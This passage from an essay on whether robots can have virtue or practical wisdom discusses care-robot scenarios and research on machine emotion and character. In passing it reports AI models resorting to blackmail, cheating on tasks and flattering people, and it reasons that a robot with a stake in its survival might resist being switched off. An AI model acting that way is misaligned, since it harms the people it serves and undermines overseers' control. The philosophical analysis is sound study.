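Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, xₜ is its internal state, and ĉₜ is its estimate of the context. The policy π turns the state and the estimate into an action. According to Zare, much of practical wisdom lies in the quality of ĉₜ, or how well the agent picks out the morally relevant features of a situation. Better search improves only π. Two robots with the same planner would treat Anna differently if only one of them registered what the phone call meant. On an ordinary evening they would behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart.

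### Doing right and being good

Suppose a robot reads every situation correctly. In 2022, Constantinescu and Crisp argued that it could behave virtuously without being virtuous. They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A passer-by, a social robot or a stone rolling down a hillside might push the child clear, with the same result. Their argument is:

1. A virtuous agent does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. The right way includes acting for the right reasons, with a wise grasp of the circumstances and from a firm character.
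2. Present robots, and those of the near future, have no feelings, no firm character and no reasons that have become part of who they are.
3. Therefore these robots can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous.

Constantinescu and Crisp think that a robot that works out how to protect children acts more like the passer-by than like the stone. They also leave open whether robots might become virtuous in the distant future.

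One reply is that few people meet this standard either. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* (Watts, 2024) cites a study by Hartshorne and May, which found that children's truthfulness at home was only weakly related to their truthfulness at school. Adults who believe they would help a stranger in trouble often walk past. Watts suggests that a computer might be consistent where people usually are not.

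Aristotle could accept that virtue is rare, and consistency is only part of a firm character. The care robot obeys its ban on theft in every corridor, but only until a technician edits the file. A language model's good conduct can depend on its prompt, as it did when the virtue-trained office assistant resorted to blackmail. The reply still has some force in practice, because a care home chooses between a robot and ordinary carers, many of whom would not meet Aristotle's standard either.

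### Is feeling necessary?

Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a desire is the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses accounts of this kind to argue that a machine could be a moral agent without any inner experience:

1. A moral agent has to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter.
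2. An agent can do all of this through states that carry information and guide reasoning and action, whether or not it feels anything.
3. Therefore an agent without consciousness could be a moral agent.

Someone can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched it. People understand that hurting an octopus is wrong, although nobody knows what its pain feels like. Semler also distinguishes affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) from cognitive empathy (representing them accurately). A robot with only cognitive empathy could recognise that Anna is frightened for her brother and act on that, without being frightened itself.

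Critics answer that everyone in these examples has felt something, and that a creature may need at least a little experience of pain to understand why pain matters. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

Even if Semler is right, it doesn't follow that a robot could have practical wisdom, because practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense requires virtue, which includes having the right feelings. Mendieta and Wagner (2024), who favour building robots on this model in *The Aristotelian Robot*, also hold that morality involves emotion before it engages reason. A functionalist who wants to call a robot wise therefore has to argue that a state could count as an emotion because of what it does.

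Some machines now have states that do part of what emotions do. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it read the stories back. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern of activity. Altering some of these patterns changed how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered people or resorted to blackmail. The researchers call these states "functional emotions", a term that leaves open whether the model feels anything.

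Zare accepts this evidence but argues that functional emotion falls short of character, which needs three further things:

- **Stakes:** Some conditions must affect the machine's own ability to keep going. It can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but not a flat battery.
- **Continuity:** Past events must change how the machine evaluates things now. A log that it can look up isn't enough.
- **A self-model:** The machine must keep track of its own limits, history and commitments, and its values must outlast a change of prompt.

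A robot that took Ben's tablet could read the log and produce a perfect apology. But on Zare's account, it could be ashamed only if the theft was part of its own history and threatened its sense of what it was.

A planning robot comes closer to having stakes than a chatbot does, because it has a battery and can plan around it. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock can do this too, yet few people would say that it minds running out of power. Zare requires variables such as battery level to reorganise the machine's attention and action, which is more than returning to a dock, though it is hard to say how much more. Zare acknowledges arguing for these conditions without demonstrating that they are necessary.

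Meeting these conditions wouldn't make the robot good, since a selfish character can be as stable as a generous one. It could also make the robot harder to control. A machine with a stake in its own survival and commitments that outlast its instructions has more reason to resist a nurse who wants to switch it off. Giving a robot the foundations of virtue would therefore mean adding some of the traits that safety researchers try to keep out.

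### A life that can go well

Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it could "construct any rules we might come up with itself". Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) quotes this as evidence that robots, like people, do best with virtues instead of rules, but adds that human virtue ethics is usually eudaimonistic. That means it ties virtue to the flourishing of the person who has it, which suggests another objection:

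1. A virtue is a trait that its possessor needs in order to flourish.
2. A robot has no life that can go well or badly for it.
3. Therefore a robot can't have virtues.

The usual reply is that machines could have virtues of their own kind. Kari Coleman proposed a virtue ethic for computational agents in a 2001 paper, which Stenseke lists among the early suggestions. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) sets conditions for a moral machine that don't require it to be happy: it must be directed towards the good, have a body, learn, and show empathy in what it does.

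*Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) develops the reply most fully. Human virtues aim at the happiness of the person who has them, whereas a robot's "virtual virtues" would aim at the well-being of the people it affects. A hammer that drives nails well isn't ethically excellent, because its purpose has nothing to do with treating anyone well. A social robot's purpose does involve treating people well, so on Okamoto's view an excellent social robot is also ethically good.

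This also answers a worry about slavery. Ryan Tonkens imagines a robotic clown that is kind to its audience and invents new tricks, but can never stop being a clown. If its virtues were like ours, keeping it in that job would wrong it. Okamoto replies that virtual virtues don't serve the clown's own happiness, so having them doesn't make the clown something people can enslave.

However, Okamoto's account leaves other people to decide the robot's highest purpose. Okamoto gives the example of a military robot with courage. Its actions also affect the people it shoots, and the army decides that their well-being counts for less. A human soldier with practical wisdom could ask whether the war was worth fighting, while the robot has courage only in a job that somebody else has judged worth doing.

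Okamoto's defence is also hard to combine with Zare's conditions for character. Okamoto can dismiss the charge of slavery only if nothing matters to the robot for its own sake, but Zare requires that some things do. The more convincing the robot's character, the more seriously the home would have to consider whether it would be wrong to make the robot work every night.

### Which objections depend on the design

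Some of these objections apply to a planner because of how people build it, while others would apply to almost any machine.

| Objection | Hand-built planner | Learned or language-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Its ends are fixed | Applies fully | Weaker: it can propose and question ends, by standards it got from training |
| Its vocabulary is fixed | Applies fully | Much weaker: it can use any fact that someone can put into words |
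| It can't rank reasons in a new case | Applies fully | Weaker: it can rank them without a stated rule, but unreliably |
| It has no character | Its rules last until someone edits them | Its dispositions can shift with prompts and further training |
| It feels nothing | Applies fully | Has functional emotions; whether it feels them is unknown |
| It has no life that can go well | Applies fully | Still applies, unless such systems turn out to have interests |

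Learning and language mainly help with judgement. A language-based planner could understand Anna's phone call without a variable for bad news and suggest that a good evening no longer included the quiz. Planners can do this more or less well, and researchers can measure and improve how well they do it. But training a planner on more data won't show whether it feels anything or whether its life can go well.

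### Wisdom as a design aim

Engineers can work towards wise behaviour without settling these questions. In *Artificial Phronēsis* (2020), the philosopher John Sullins calls the goal artificial phronesis, a functional equivalent of practical wisdom that would let a machine act ethically "even in novel situations that require creative solutions". Sullins thinks a machine would need it to be a moral agent on a par with people, but takes no position on whether any machine will achieve it.

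The case for trying to give robots practical wisdom starts from the claim that any situation of real consequence happens only once in a person's life. If so, past examples never fully determine what to do, and a robot that relies on them will eventually fail. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins concludes that the effort to bring robots into daily life will fail unless designers solve this problem. This is too sweeping, because much of a care robot's work is the same every evening. The conclusion is more plausible for a companion robot that has to respond to bereavements and quarrels. Sullins looks for a solution in John Dewey, who tried to ground practical wisdom in nature. If Dewey succeeded, agents other than humans might have it too.

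Vallor supports the aim but expects it to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. She compares it to designing a legal-aid program to have the wisdom of a Supreme Court justice. The ideal is useful because it shows what simpler designs lack. For example, asking what a wise carer would do about the rule on assent might have brought the unconscious resident to mind sooner.

The most detailed attempt to turn part of virtue into logic comes from Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn what virtue is by admiring particular individuals. Applied to a robot watching a nurse, their definitions work in four steps:

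1. The robot admires an act if the act pleases it and it believes that somebody else did the act and that its total value was positive.
2. Once the robot has admired the nurse's acts n times, she becomes an exemplar.
3. If the nurse does the same type of act in at least m situations, the robot generalises from them and attributes a trait to her.
4. The robot adopts the trait and acts on it whenever a situation of that general type arises.

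In their simulation, an agent watches a seller describe a new item as new and an old one as old. It learns a simple form of honesty and then describes a third item truthfully. The program took 3.6 seconds. The researchers told the agent in advance that the seller was an exemplar, so the run tested whether it could learn the trait but not whether it could come to admire the seller.

These definitions don't separate the trait that earned the admiration from the exemplar's other habits. If the nurse takes a break whenever a colleague arrives, the robot can learn to do that too. The definition of a virtue has the same problem, since any trait counts as a virtue if enough virtuous agents have it. The robot also learns a general rule. After seeing a nurse tell the truth to Jack and to Jill, it would tell the truth to everyone, including the confused resident who asks for her dead husband. Groff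 and Symons would see this robot as similar to the nice teenager. Govindarajulu and colleagues call their work an initial formalisation and leave open where the values behind the admiration should come from.

### What depends on the answer

To trust a robot, Anna's family need to know what it will do and whether its explanations are accurate. Whether it is really wise matters less for trust than it may seem. Sullins (2023) proposes letting people in elder care hear a robot's "inner dialog" as it reasons through an ethical problem, and argues that this dialogue also plays a part in practical wisdom. But Sullins describes it in *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech* as an extra process added mainly for the user's benefit. If the dialogue doesn't affect the decision, it could reassure Anna's family without telling them why the robot acted. A planner's log is less engaging to listen to,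 but it records the rules and facts that determined the plan.

Whether the robot can be responsible depends more directly on what it is. Coleman points out that computers now advise, decide and act, and people examine those roles when they look for someone to blame. She suggests investigating whether responsible computers are possible instead of assuming that every computer is a tool. On Semler's account, a machine that understood why taking Ben's tablet was wrong could be blameworthy even if it felt no remorse. But no planner described so far clearly meets Semler's conditions, so the managers and designers who put the robot on the corridor still have to answer to Ben, and calling the robot wise too early would give them an excuse not to. Semler adds that being a moral agent wouldn't by itself qualify a machine for a job such as sentencing criminals.

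The answer matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. If a robot has some substitute for the unease that alerts a carer, it may give Anna the same care. Otherwise, its care will fall short in unusual cases, which are also the hardest to test. Zare proposes temporarily disturbing a system's internal states, then checking whether it returns to appropriate behaviour without the original prompt once the disturbance ends. Testers would compare it with a second system that behaves identically in ordinary tests but learned only to satisfy the evaluators. A return to its earlier behaviour would show that the system's disposition was stable, but people would still have to judge whether that disposition was good.

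They need practical wisdom of their own for that, which takes experience. If a home has a robot handle difficult evenings, its younger carers get fewer chances to gain that experience.
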